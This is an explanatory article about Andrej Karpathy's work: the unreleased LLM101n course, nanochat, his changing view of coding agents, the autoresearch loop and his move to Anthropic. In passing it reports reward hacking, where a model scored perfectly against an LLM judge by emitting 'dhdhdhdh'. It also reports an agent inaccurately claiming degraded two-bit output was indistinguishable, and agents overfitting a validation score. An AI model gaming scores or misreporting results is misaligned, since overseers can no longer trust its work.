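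The gain on exams taken without AI help was 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. Students' engagement and satisfaction did not measurably change. The trial was too small to show which of the many tools worked.

A second university trial had the opposite result. According to Stanford SCALE's summary, Jing Liu and colleagues found that access to an AI tutor integrated into a course lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. Final grades often include coursework as well as exams, so the two trials may not measure the same thing. But combining a teacher with an AI assistant clearly doesn't reliably improve results by itself.

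Li and colleagues credit their positive result to instructors who knew their students and could adjust the tools. Eureka Labs originally wanted one expert to design a course for strangers all over the world, which would lose much of that advantage. The evidence better supports the plan Karpathy described in 2025, with a teacher and students in the same building. His students would also have chosen to come, unlike the pupils in Tennessee, so motivation might have been less of a problem.

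### What he released by May 2026

LLM101n was the only product Eureka Labs announced. Its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, consists of an outline and a warning that "this course does not yet exist". In June 2024, before the company's launch, Karpathy had added that there was "no specific timeline", according to the forum discussion *Andrej Karpathy is starting Eureka Labs, an "AI Native School"*. He last changed the page on 1 August 2024, 16 days after the launch, and archived it until the course is ready. Good First Issue's *karpathy repositories*, a listing from June 2026, still gives that date for the last change. By then 37,263 people had bookmarked the page, and the course was still unavailable.

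Despite the abandoned page, Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that he was building the course, but still had to write much of the material between the basics and the final project and hire the teaching assistants. There is no sign that any cohort began.

| Work | Date | Size | Audience | Company or personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm.c | April 2024 | About 4,000 lines by late May | Experienced programmers | Personal, before the company |
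| *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* | June 2024 | 4-hour video | Programmers | Personal, before the company |
| LLM101n | July 2024 (announced) | Outline only | Beginners in AI | Company, never opened |
| *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* | February 2025 | 3½-hour video | General public | Personal |
| *How I use LLMs* | February 2025 | 2-hour video | General public | Personal |
| nanochat | October 2025 | About 8,000 lines | Programmers | Personal, but intended for LLM101n |

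Karpathy posted the videos on his own YouTube channel, where they are free to watch. *Deep Dive* covers the same training stages as *State of GPT*, but more slowly and for people who don't program. *How I use LLMs* is a practical guide with examples from his own life. He had learned the value of video from micrograd. In a comment that Willison quoted, he wrote that interest in the same code grew almost a hundredfold when he filmed himself building it.

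Karpathy had written llm.c before founding the company, but it would have suited a course that promised to teach C and CUDA. Willison reported that by late May 2024 llm.c could train the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in 90 minutes for about $20.

It is less clear whether nanochat was a Eureka Labs project. Goldman (2025), in *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?*, says Karpathy released it for his education startup. But the code was in Karpathy's personal GitHub account, and in *nanochat* (2025), his description of the project, he says only that it "will become the capstone project" of LLM101n. It is best described as a personal project that was supposed to become part of a company product.

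### How nanochat works

nanoGPT, Karpathy's earlier program, covered only pretraining. With nanochat, a student can carry out every stage needed to make a small chatbot and read all the code, which came to 8,304 lines in October 2025. One command runs these stages on a rented computer with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs:

1. **Tokenizer.** The program builds a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens from common pieces of text.
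2. **Pretraining.** The model trains on educational web pages.
3. **Midtraining.** It trains on conversations, multiple-choice questions and school maths problems, and so learns the format of a chat.
4. **Supervised finetuning.** It trains on a further selection of conversations and worked answers.
5. **Reinforcement learning (optional).** It practises on school maths problems.

At the end, the student can talk to the model on a simple web page. The standard model has 561 million weights. Karpathy's rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens for each weight, or about 11.2 billion tokens in this case. The amount of computation *C* is roughly six operations per weight per token:

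$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (5.61 \times 10^{8}) \times (1.12 \times 10^{10}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{19}$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. About two of the six operations go into making the prediction and four into backpropagation. The result agrees with Karpathy's own figure of 4 × 10¹⁹. The whole run took 3 hours and 51 minutes, and at $24 an hour it cost about $92.

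The resulting chatbot is very weak. On a test of school maths problems, it got 2.5% right after midtraining, 4.6% after finetuning and 7.6% after reinforcement learning. It scored 31% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing would earn 25%. Karpathy compared using it to talking to a kindergartener. He also spent about $800 training a model with 1.9 billion weights. That model outperformed GPT-2 but was far behind current models.

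nanochat is more useful as a teaching tool. A student can change the training data or the network, run everything again and see how the scores change. Other people have adopted it too, and in August 2026 Nvidia was offering its own guide, *Train a Chat Model with NanoChat*.

### GPT-2 for $73

*Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) explains how Karpathy reached GPT-2's level for much less money in January 2026. He compared the models using CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. The largest GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and the $92 model from October had scored 0.2219. The January model scored 0.2585 after 3.04 hours of training on the same kind of rented machine.

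For the original GPT-2, Karpathy assumed 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each:

$$32 \times 168 \times \$8 = \$43{,}008 \qquad 3.04 \times \$24 \approx \$73$$

The ratio is about 589, which he rounds to 600. Over seven years, that means each year's cost was about 40% of the previous year's, since $(73/43{,}008)^{1/7} \approx 0.40$. His arithmetic is right, but the 2019 figure is a reconstruction from a Reddit thread and a published description of the model, not from OpenAI's accounts. Neither figure includes the experiments needed to find a good training recipe. The $73 covers only pretraining, not the pauses for testing or the later stages that turn the model into a chatbot.

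Karpathy attributes the fall to better chips, software, training methods and data. His own progress suggests that large savings are possible without better chips. In October he had estimated that nanochat would need about 12 hours, or $288, to beat GPT-2. In just over three months he cut that cost by three quarters on the same hardware. In early March, switching to a different training dataset reduced the time to 2.02 hours, or about $48. By then he was starting to let coding agents do the tuning.

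## What changed his view of AI coding agents in the winter of 2025–26?

Coding agents improved sharply in late 2025, and Karpathy changed how he worked within weeks. A coding agent is an LLM that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. In November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it. He reversed his view of agents' ability to program, but didn't withdraw his broader October forecast that agents able to do an employee's job were about a decade away.

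### Vibe coding

Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post on X (reprinted in Fowler, 2026, *Vibe Coding*) for a way of programming meant to let him "forget that the code even exists". He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in LLM, and dictating his requests aloud. He asked for changes as small as halving the padding on a sidebar because he was too lazy to find the right line. He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back in without comment. If the model couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away.

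He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Many readers missed that limit and began using the term for any programming with AI. When Willison complained about this in March, Karpathy replied that he rarely went "full out" himself. More often he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and asked questions until he understood how the pieces worked.

The limit matters because code nobody has read can expose passwords or private data, as Fowler points out, and can be hard to change later, even for an LLM. These risks are tolerable in a program that only its author uses.

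### The October interview

In his interview with Patel on 17 October 2025, Karpathy said he had called this the decade of agents in reaction to predictions that 2025 would be the *year* of agents. He used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, every day and found them "extremely impressive". But by "agent" he meant something like an employee or an intern, and he said nobody could yet give an intern's job to an AI because "they just don't work".

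Karpathy thought agents lacked continual learning. If you correct an intern on Monday, the intern remembers on Tuesday. An LLM can use a correction while it is in the context window, but the weights don't change, so the next session starts without it. Karpathy suspected that people move the day's lessons into long-term memory during sleep, and said LLMs had no equivalent. He also thought the models weren't intelligent enough and were poor at operating a computer.

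Karpathy's ten-year estimate was an intuition, and he said "it just feels like a decade to me". He based it on about 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI and on his sense that these problems were solvable but difficult.

Karpathy's complaint about coding agents came from writing nanochat, his small ChatGPT-like system, where he had found them "not net useful". The program trains on eight GPUs at once. Each GPU computes gradients from its own examples, and the program has to combine them before it updates the weights. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own shorter routine, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also added error handling he didn't need and used outdated functions.

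Agents did write some of the code for the project's results report, where mistakes mattered little. They also helped him rewrite the tokenizer in Rust, a programming language he didn't know well. He felt safe doing that because he had a Python version he fully understood and tests to compare the two.

Karpathy concluded that the models were weak at "code that has never been written before". AI research consists largely of such code, so he doubted that AI would soon automate that research. Autocomplete was his "sweet spot" for the time being. He went to the right place in the file and typed a few letters, and the model finished the line.

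Karpathy's decision not to vibe code nanochat was consistent with his earlier advice, since he had recommended vibe coding for throwaway programs and people were going to study nanochat line by line. Futurism, however, commented that even the "godfather of vibe coding" didn't trust the technology with his own project.

After the interview caused a stir, Karpathy posted a long clarification. Roytburg (2025) reports in Fortune that he called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than those of AI enthusiasts. But he also said that ten years would be a "very bullish" forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that does any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He disputed the timing but still expected enormous changes within a working lifetime.

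### The models of November

At the start of November, programmers widely considered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best model. Four releases that month overtook it in turn: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Willison says in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that coding agents went from "often-work to mostly-work". Programmers could now use them all day without spending most of that time fixing their mistakes.

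The new models are a better explanation for Karpathy's change of view than the agent software around them, which was older. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been generally available since May. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) notes that Anthropic launched a web version on 20 October, three days after the interview. That launch is unlikely to have persuaded Karpathy, because he later praised Claude Code for running on the user's own computer, with the user's own files and settings.

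### Four statements in ten weeks

On 19 December Karpathy published *2025 LLM Year in Review*, in which he called Claude Code the "first convincing demonstration" of an LLM agent. He now defined an agent more loosely than he had in October, as something that reasons and uses tools in a loop to solve a long problem. He also wrote that AI had become good enough in 2025 to build impressive programs from English alone. He had vibe coded several small apps, including some he used to find a single bug and then threw away.

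A week later he posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the past year's tools, and that failing to do so was a "skill issue". He compared the tools to an alien tool that had arrived without a manual. The post had 16 million views when Weichart (2026) copied it in *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape*. In a reply, Karpathy added that the tool mostly shot pellets and sometimes misfired, but occasionally fired a laser beam that melted the problem.

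In late January he said he had gone from 80% manual coding and 20% agents to the reverse in a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called it the biggest change to his way of programming in about two decades. He said agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December. The main benefit for him was that he could take on projects that hadn't been worth the effort before.

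The same notes list many faults in the agents, which a commenter quoted in a Hacker News thread under bigwheels (2026). The agents made wrong assumptions and carried on without checking them. They seldom asked questions or objected to a bad idea. They might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, and cut them to 100 as soon as he suggested it. He advised people to watch the agents "like a hawk" on any code they cared about. He also thought the excitement about swarms of agents was "too much for right now".

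In his best-known statement on the subject, on 25 February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though there were "a number of asterisks" (Willison (2026)). He said they could now stick with long tasks and finish them. For example, he described in English a dashboard for analysing home video, and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems along the way. Three months earlier it would have taken him a weekend, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

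By then he had also proposed the name "agentic engineering" for the new way of working, in a post on 4 February that gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reprints. Agents write the code 99% of the time, and a person directs them and checks the result. The aim is to gain speed "without any compromise on the quality of the software". Unlike a vibe coder, who ignores the code, an agentic engineer remains responsible for it and needs enough skill to recognise bad work.

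### Did agents really fail before December?

Some programmers had switched much earlier. Ronacher (2025) recalls in *A Year Of Vibes* that by June he was using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off". *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes two jumps, one in the summer of 2025 and one in the winter. The writer estimates that agents helped with 20% of his coding in August and about 60% after the second jump.

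Karpathy's own accounts also vary. In October he called the agents impressive, though not for nanochat. In a later write-up of a talk, reprinted by MarketNews, he says the tools of 2025 were useful but needed frequent correction, which is more accurate than "basically didn't work".

His "skill issue" remark suggests that part of the change was in how he used the tools, but that can't have been all of it, because many other programmers noticed an improvement in the same few weeks. The type of work probably mattered too. Osmani's *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* suggests that the 80/20 switch may apply more to new or personal projects than to large existing programs. Karpathy's video dashboard was new and personal, so it was a much easier test than nanochat. His percentages were also rough impressions, not measurements.

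### Why programming improved first

Karpathy had published an explanation, *Verifiability*, in November, before the reversal. He argued that ordinary software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts efficiently, and have each one scored automatically.

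Programming meets all three. A computer can restore the original files in a moment, run thousands of attempts in parallel and test every result. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the weights then move in this direction:

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_w \log p_w(y) \,\big]$$

Here *y* is an attempt, such as a program, by the model with weights *w*. Its reward $r(y)$ is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and *J* is the average reward. The last term is the change in the weights that would make the same attempt more likely. Failed attempts contribute nothing because their reward is zero, and training makes every token of the successful ones more likely.

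The model must succeed occasionally or it has nothing to learn from. If it solves a problem 3% of the time, 100 attempts have about a 95% chance of including a success, but that chance falls to 0.1% if it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. Karpathy told Patel that his early web agents at OpenAI had this problem because they almost never earned a reward.

The method is crude because it gives a long attempt a single score, so training also reinforces any wrong turns on the way to a right answer. Karpathy compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw".

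When no test can check a model's output, as with an essay, a developer can use another LLM as a judge to score it, but the model in training may learn to exploit errors in the judge's scoring. Karpathy described a model that suddenly began to get perfect marks for maths. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge had never encountered and happened to score at 100%. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the model may find another string that also scores highly.

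Willison attributes the November improvement to this kind of training, which OpenAI and Anthropic had used on code for most of 2025. This is a good explanation for why programming moved ahead of other work, and it fits the faults that remained in January, since a bloated program can pass the same tests as a tidy one. But the companies haven't published enough to show how much of the improvement came from this training.

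Other reasons were that code is text, which suits an LLM, and that programmers already had software that displays exactly what has changed in a file. Karpathy contrasted this with slides, for which nothing comparable existed. In April 2026, in a remark that Willison quotes, he added that businesses pay well for programming, so AI companies assign more of their staff to it.

### How much did he change his mind?

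Wiblin (2026) says Karpathy called agents "slop" in October and "completely reversed his view" two months later. In the October remarks, Karpathy said the industry was pretending that the results were amazing when they were slop, but a few sentences later he added, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work."

Much of the apparent reversal comes from the two meanings of "agent". The day after the interview, Willison agreed that an AI able to replace a person and learn on the job wasn't coming in 2025, but said that coding agents were already here. Karpathy's "They just don't work" was about that kind of human replacement, while his praise that winter was for coding agents. In the December review, he wrote that he still held the view he had given Patel, that progress would be rapid and a lot of work remained.

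He did reverse himself on programming, though. In about two months, autocomplete went from his preferred way to write code to a minor one. His argument about unusual code didn't last either, because by March 2026 he had agents running experiments to improve nanochat itself.

### The ten-year estimate in late 2026

A decade was far too long an estimate for programming. By mid-2026 an agent could build a complete, working video game from one prompt, as Willison found with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Karpathy wrote in June that working software increasingly came "out on a tap".

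Other jobs are harder to judge. In July Wiblin described a real café and a shop where AI managers dealt with staff, suppliers and official paperwork, and concluded that agents still struggled with such messy work. Companies have released stronger models since, so the gap between this work and coding may be smaller now. The verifiability argument is a reason to expect a gap, because a café manager can't run the same week a thousand times, and it may take months to find out whether hiring someone was a good decision.

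In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz objected at the time that a decade was too long. He noted that an agent by Karpathy's definition would be close to full AGI. The speed of progress in programming supports his objection, but only 14 months of the ten years have passed. Karpathy also named no milestones for checking the forecast before then.

He told Patel that in the transition he expected, AI might handle 80% of the work in a call centre, for example, and pass the other 20% to people, who would each supervise several AIs. He thought this was likely to happen early in call centres because the work is repetitive and entirely digital. His own programming reached the same 80/20 split about two months later.

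## What did his autoresearch experiment show?

Autoresearch showed that a coding agent can run its own experiments for two days and speed up the training of a small language model. The agent worked on nanochat, which Karpathy thought he had already tuned well, and its changes let nanochat match GPT-2 in 11% less training time. Most of these changes were corrections and better settings rather than new ideas, and the models were tiny by current standards.

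### How the loop works

Karpathy released a public version on 7 March 2026, a stripped-down nanochat of about 630 lines that trains a small model on one GPU. Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch*, the project's description, that three files matter. The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the network and the training procedure, but it may not change `prepare.py`, which prepares the text and scores the model. `program.md` contains a person's instructions in plain English.

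1. A person writes the instructions and starts a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex.
2. The agent runs the training file unchanged to get a starting score.
3. It thinks of a possible improvement and edits the training file.
4. The edited file trains a new model for five minutes.
5. The program scores the model on text that was not in its training data.
6. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the previous version.
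7. The agent goes back to step 3 and continues until someone stops it.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses Karpathy's autoresearch program to test other research agents. Under the rules in the paper, a run that crashes counts as a failure unless the agent can quickly fix an obvious bug. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

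Karpathy described the project as "part code, part sci-fi, and a pinch of psychosis". The sci-fi is a mock history at the top of the project page, written from a future in which swarms of agents do all AI research and nobody can read their code. AI wrote about 90% of the instructions, according to Garry Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*.

### The score and the time limit

The score is called validation bits per byte. It measures how well the model predicts the held-out text, and lower is better:

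$$\text{bpb} = \frac{-\sum_i \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\ln 2 \cdot \sum_i b_i}$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the model's probability for each token, and $b_i$ is that token's length in bytes. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. The score is also the number of bits per byte the model would in principle need to store the text in compressed form. VentureBeat reported that the agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in one overnight session of 126 experiments. At the lower score, a 1,000-byte passage would take about 970 bits instead of 998.

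Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models with different vocabularies. Suppose one model's tokens average four bytes and its loss is 2.8 nats per token, while another's average two bytes and its loss is 1.5. The second model has a lower loss per token, but it makes twice as many predictions to cover the same text. The first therefore has the lower loss per byte, at 1.01 bits compared with 1.08. In the public program this matters mainly to people who adapt it, since the agent can't change the tokenizer.

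The five-minute limit also makes runs with networks of different sizes comparable. A larger network usually learns more from each example but takes longer to process it, so enlarging the network helps only if the benefit outweighs the lost training. One of the first changes the agent kept halved the batch, the number of tokens the model processes before each weight update, from about 524,000 to 262,000. This let the model update its weights more often in the same five minutes.

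Karpathy acknowledges that people with different GPUs can't compare their scores. Another drawback is that five minutes on a small model can favour the wrong settings for a big one. In February, for example, he had doubled nanochat's batch size from about 500,000 tokens to a million. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the project's record of its fastest runs, the old size suited a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with the larger size.

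### Seven hundred changes in two days

According to the leaderboard, the result that made the project famous came from "a private version of autoresearch" that worked on a 12-layer nanochat model. Many reports describe the public five-minute, one-GPU program but give the private version's results.

Accounts also differ on how long the run lasted. Karpathy started it three days before he posted the results, but it ran for only about two days, according to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*. The leaderboard dates the new record to 9 March 2026, so the run probably began around 6 March, the day before the public release.

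| Run | Experiments | Changes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public program, chart at release | 83 | 15 | not given |
| Public program, overnight | 126 | not given | 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte |
| Full nanochat on eight GPUs, at release | 276 | 29 | still running |
| Private version, 12-layer model | about 700 | about 20 | GPT-2's level in 1.80 hours, down from 2.02 |

Tan's article has the figures for the first and third runs. It is unclear whether the third was an early stage of the fourth.

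Karpathy applied the 20 or so changes to a 24-layer model, the size he was using to match GPT-2. They worked there too, cutting training time by 10.9%, which lowers the cost from about $48 to $43.

Training involves some chance, so a single fast run would prove little. Karpathy had trained the previous record's model seven times, and its scores on CORE, the set of 22 tests, ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, with three of them below GPT-2's 0.2565. He trained the new model five times and got an average of 0.2690, up from 0.2571. The improvement is very unlikely to be luck, because the gain of 0.012 is more than twice the standard deviation of the earlier scores, which is about 0.005. He also used about 8% less training text per weight.

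The score on the validation text improved much less, from 0.71854 to 0.71808. Karpathy didn't shorten the training further because he wanted the score to stay below the old figure.

### What the agent found

gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) lists the main changes from Karpathy's post. The easiest to explain is a missing multiplier in attention, the transformer's weighting of its inputs. nanochat adjusts the query and key vectors to a standard length before comparing them. This keeps training stable, but it also limits how far apart the resulting scores can be. The solution is to multiply the scores by a number *s* before turning them into shares.

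Suppose the relevant token has a score of 1 and two other earlier tokens have scores of 0. Without a multiplier, the relevant token gets 58% of the attention, and the other two get 21% each. If the multiplier *s* is 3, the relevant token gets 91%. Karpathy had left the multiplier out, so the model's attention was too diffuse.

The agent also noticed that nanochat had no regularization on its value embeddings, a large table of extra vectors that the model looks up for each token. Programmers normally regularize such a table, for instance by shrinking the numbers slightly at every step, so that the model is less likely to memorise its training text, but Karpathy had forgotten to do so. Other changes let some layers look further back in the text, or adjusted the starting weights and the settings that control each update.

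Karpathy had been doing this kind of work by hand for about two decades and called it "wild" to see an agent do all of it. He also said the changes weren't novel or groundbreaking research. An expert could have found any of them, but would have had to run hundreds of failed experiments to find them all.

### Was it only automatic tuning?

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of methods that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years to choose a network's design and settings automatically. He replied that the older searches for network designs were "totally useless by comparison" (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). Those systems mostly tried random variations or used evolutionary algorithms, whereas an LLM can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and search the internet.

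The argument continued on Hacker News, in a discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (posted by hopechong, 2026). One user thought most of the improvements would have been found much faster with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to estimate which combination of settings to try next. Karpathy called the comparison short-sighted, but conceded that the agent tended towards this kind of tuning if its instructions were vague. He had considered calling the project "autotune".

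The critics are largely right about the first run. Batch sizes and learning rates are numbers, and older methods search numbers efficiently once someone has listed which ones to vary. But those methods would not have found the missing multiplier unless someone had thought to list it.

In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to get ideas from modded-nanogpt, a community project in which people compete to train a small GPT as fast as possible. The agent did more tuning and also wrote code for new parts of the network. Two of them helped, including a "smear gate", which mixes a little of the previous token into each one. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, in a leaderboard entry that RepoPilot dates to 14 March. A program that only adjusts numbers could not have written that code, but the ideas came from other people's work, and Karpathy had told the agent where to look.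 This round is therefore better evidence of skill at adapting ideas than of originality.

### Fitting the score

The day after the release, users asked whether so many experiments would "spoil" the validation text. If 700 changes had no real effect, the best score would still beat the average by about three standard deviations by chance. An agent that keeps whatever scores best will therefore keep some changes that scored well by chance, along with some that happen to suit that text.

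When another user doubted that the overnight improvement was noticeable, Karpathy replied that the gains were "real and substantial". He had good evidence for the long run's gains, because the changes carried over to a larger model and raised its CORE score, which the agent wasn't trying to improve. The evidence from the overnight runs is less convincing. One of the 15 changes on the release chart, a warmup that starts training with smaller updates, didn't help when a later session tried it again.

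Later work with agents found that useless changes accumulate. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest behind modded-nanogpt, and then removed the components of the best solutions one at a time. In the most thorough of these clean-ups, it also let Claude readjust some settings. The record improved by about 20 training steps because some of the components had been making the results worse. The clean-ups took only about 5% of all the runs.

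A bad choice of score is harder to correct. Willison (2026) describes how the programmer Dan Woods had Claude run 90 experiments to get a 397-billion-weight model working on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory. The model reached more than 5.5 tokens a second, partly because many of its weights were stored with two bits each. Claude reported that the output was indistinguishable from the four-bit version's. Woods then discovered that the model could no longer use tools properly, so he went back to four bits, which reduced the speed to 4.36 tokens a second.

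*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) uses recordings of Quran recitation to examine whether agents in such a loop pursue the goal a person had in mind or only the literal score, and whether it helps to add a second set of held-out data and tell the agents about it. Most tests of coding agents don't measure this, because they give the agent a well-defined task, such as fixing a bug.

### Liquid and other uses

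Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, made the best-known use of autoresearch outside AI training. He had first tried it on an AI model for internal company data, where 37 experiments overnight produced a 19% improvement, according to Kahn. He then used a variant on Liquid, the software that Shopify's online shops use to turn templates into web pages. Lütke wrote the first version of Liquid in 2005, and hundreds of people had worked on it since.

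Here the score was the time Liquid took to read a template and produce the page. After about 120 experiments, Lütke proposed 93 code changes that together made Liquid 53% faster on the benchmark and cut its requests for memory by 61%. For one change, the agent prepared the text form of every whole number from 0 to 999 in advance, which saved 267 conversions each time Liquid produced the benchmark page. Willison thought the 974 existing tests were essential because they let the agent check that each faster version still worked. The tests also make this a stronger case than Woods's, where the checks on quality were weak.

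Other early trials had less clear results. VentureBeat reports that Hyperspace, an AI company, had 35 agents on different computers share their discoveries during 333 experiments. The agents "rediscovered" several standard techniques in 17 hours, but this isn't very impressive, because their LLMs had almost certainly been trained on text about those techniques. On one user's Mac Mini, 26 of 35 experiments failed or crashed.

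Researchers soon began changing the loop itself. The original follows a single line of improvements and drops any change that doesn't help immediately, so it can miss changes that only help in combination. For example, a larger network might be better only with a lower learning rate. If each change alone makes the score worse, the loop rejects both unless the agent tries them together. *RoboPhD* (2026) compares a general version of autoresearch with two alternatives. One of them, GEPA, keeps every version that is the best on at least one test problem, even if its overall score is lower.

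More agents don't necessarily help, either. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) adapted Karpathy's training file and gave each experiment 300 or 600 seconds. In one arrangement, up to three workers and a coordinator each proposed a change in every round. In another, agents worked as a team and improved the score more slowly at first. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented computers, gave a single agent 16 GPUs. A Hacker News user calculated from its results that the agent reached the same score in about an eighth of the time it would take with one GPU, so it made half as much progress per GPU.

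### The "final boss battle"

When he posted his results in March 2026, Karpathy predicted that all the leading AI companies would adopt the method, calling it "the final boss battle" in the post that Kahn quotes. He admitted it would be "a lot more complex at scale of course", since those companies' training code is far larger than his 630 lines. But he considered the rest "just engineering" and was confident it would work.

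He expected a company to have a swarm of agents tune small models together, then test the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. People could "(optionally) contribute on the edges". He wanted the agents to resemble a research community more than a single PhD student.

Testing changes on a small model first saves a great deal of computing. At 1.8 hours each, testing 700 changes on the 24-layer model would have taken about 52 days on the same machine, instead of two. But the approach works only if changes that help small models also help large ones. Karpathy's 20 changes still helped when he doubled the number of layers. A month earlier, his batch size had failed to carry over in a similar test, and the models at leading companies are many thousands of times more expensive to train than nanochat. An idea that helps only at that scale would be rejected in the small-model tests.

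Some evidence suggests that others could build on the method. In April METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, listed the nanochat speedups among its anecdotal evidence that agents can contribute to AI research. According to a post by CLS (2026), *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*, the start-up Recursive reported in June the best results yet on nanochat and the NanoGPT speedrun, using one system that it hadn't adapted to either. However, both are contests to train small models.

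Kahn points out that Karpathy's agent was not improving itself, because it was working on a much smaller and weaker model than the one that powered it. At a leading AI company, the agents could be helping to train their own successors. Two months after the prediction, Karpathy joined Anthropic to work on a similar task.

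## Why did he join Anthropic, and what was he hired to do?

Karpathy said he joined Anthropic because he expected the next few years of work on LLMs to be "especially formative" and wanted to return to research. Anthropic hired him to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining. In an interview two months earlier, he had talked at length about what a researcher gains and loses by working at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models. The interview explains the move better than the announcement does, though neither explains why he chose Anthropic over OpenAI.

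### The announcement

Karpathy announced the move on X on 19 May 2026, in a post reproduced by Quartz (2026). He wrote that he was very excited to join the team and "get back to R&D". He said he remained "deeply passionate about education" and planned to resume that work "in time". Fortune reported that the post had nearly three million views within an hour.

Karpathy started that week on the pretraining team under Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of pretraining, according to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder and former Tesla AI executive Karpathy joins Anthropic* (Kachwala, 2026). Joseph had also worked at OpenAI before becoming one of Anthropic's early employees. In his own post, Joseph wrote that Karpathy would build a team "focused on using Claude to accelerate pretraining research itself", and that he couldn't think of anyone better suited to do it. Anthropic gave Axios a similar description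 of the job (*OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*).

Pretraining researchers decide which text to use, how to design the network, how large each weight update should be and how to keep thousands of GPUs busy. They try ideas on small models first, as Karpathy did with nanochat, then extrapolate to full runs, often with a curve such as $L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$. Here *L* is the loss after an amount of computation *C*, $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that more computation can't remove, and researchers estimate $L_\infty$, *a* and *b* from small runs. Suppose that in a small test the removable part, $aC^{-b}$, is 5% higher for recipe B than for recipe A, but shrinks by 12% with every tenfold increase in computation, compared with 10% for A. B overtakes A at about 150 times the computation of the small test, so a researcher who tested only one small size would pick the wrong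 recipe for a large run. An AI could save time by writing the code for each variant, starting the runs, fixing crashes and comparing the results, but the runs would take just as long unless it also made the training code faster.

Fortune inferred that Karpathy's job would be more or less to teach Anthropic his autoresearch method. The job and the method are clearly related, but Joseph's post doesn't mention autoresearch, and neither he nor Anthropic said how the new team would work.

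The job will probably also require Karpathy to manage the team he builds, at least at first, and he had come to dislike managing before he left Tesla. His post mentions only the research.

### What he said in March

According to Alberto, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, asked publicly on 12 March 2026 why Karpathy wasn't at a frontier lab at what Brown considered the most pivotal time since the industrial revolution. Sarah Guo asked Karpathy the same question on her podcast *No Priors*, pointing out that he could be doing autoresearch with a lot of computing power and a group of colleagues. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, dates the interview to Friday 20 March.

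Karpathy called it "a very loaded question", according to the transcript on Versolexis, and began with the reasons to stay outside the AI labs. One was that people at the labs profit from building a technology they expect to change humanity dramatically. He said OpenAI's founders were trying to solve this problem in 2015 and that it was still not fully resolved.

Karpathy also felt freer to speak outside a lab. Inside one, he said, there are things you can't say and things the organisation would like you to say. Nobody forces you, but you feel the pressure in awkward conversations and odd looks. He felt "a bit more aligned with humanity" outside because he wasn't under that pressure.

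He also doubted how much influence an employee would have when it mattered most. He thought the stakes were still fairly low, so everyone could be pleasant about disagreements. If the stakes became very high, he thought, a researcher might contribute ideas, but somebody else would be in charge. This is a good objection to the common argument that people who worry about AI should join a lab to steer it, though it applies less to someone who joins mainly to do research or to learn.

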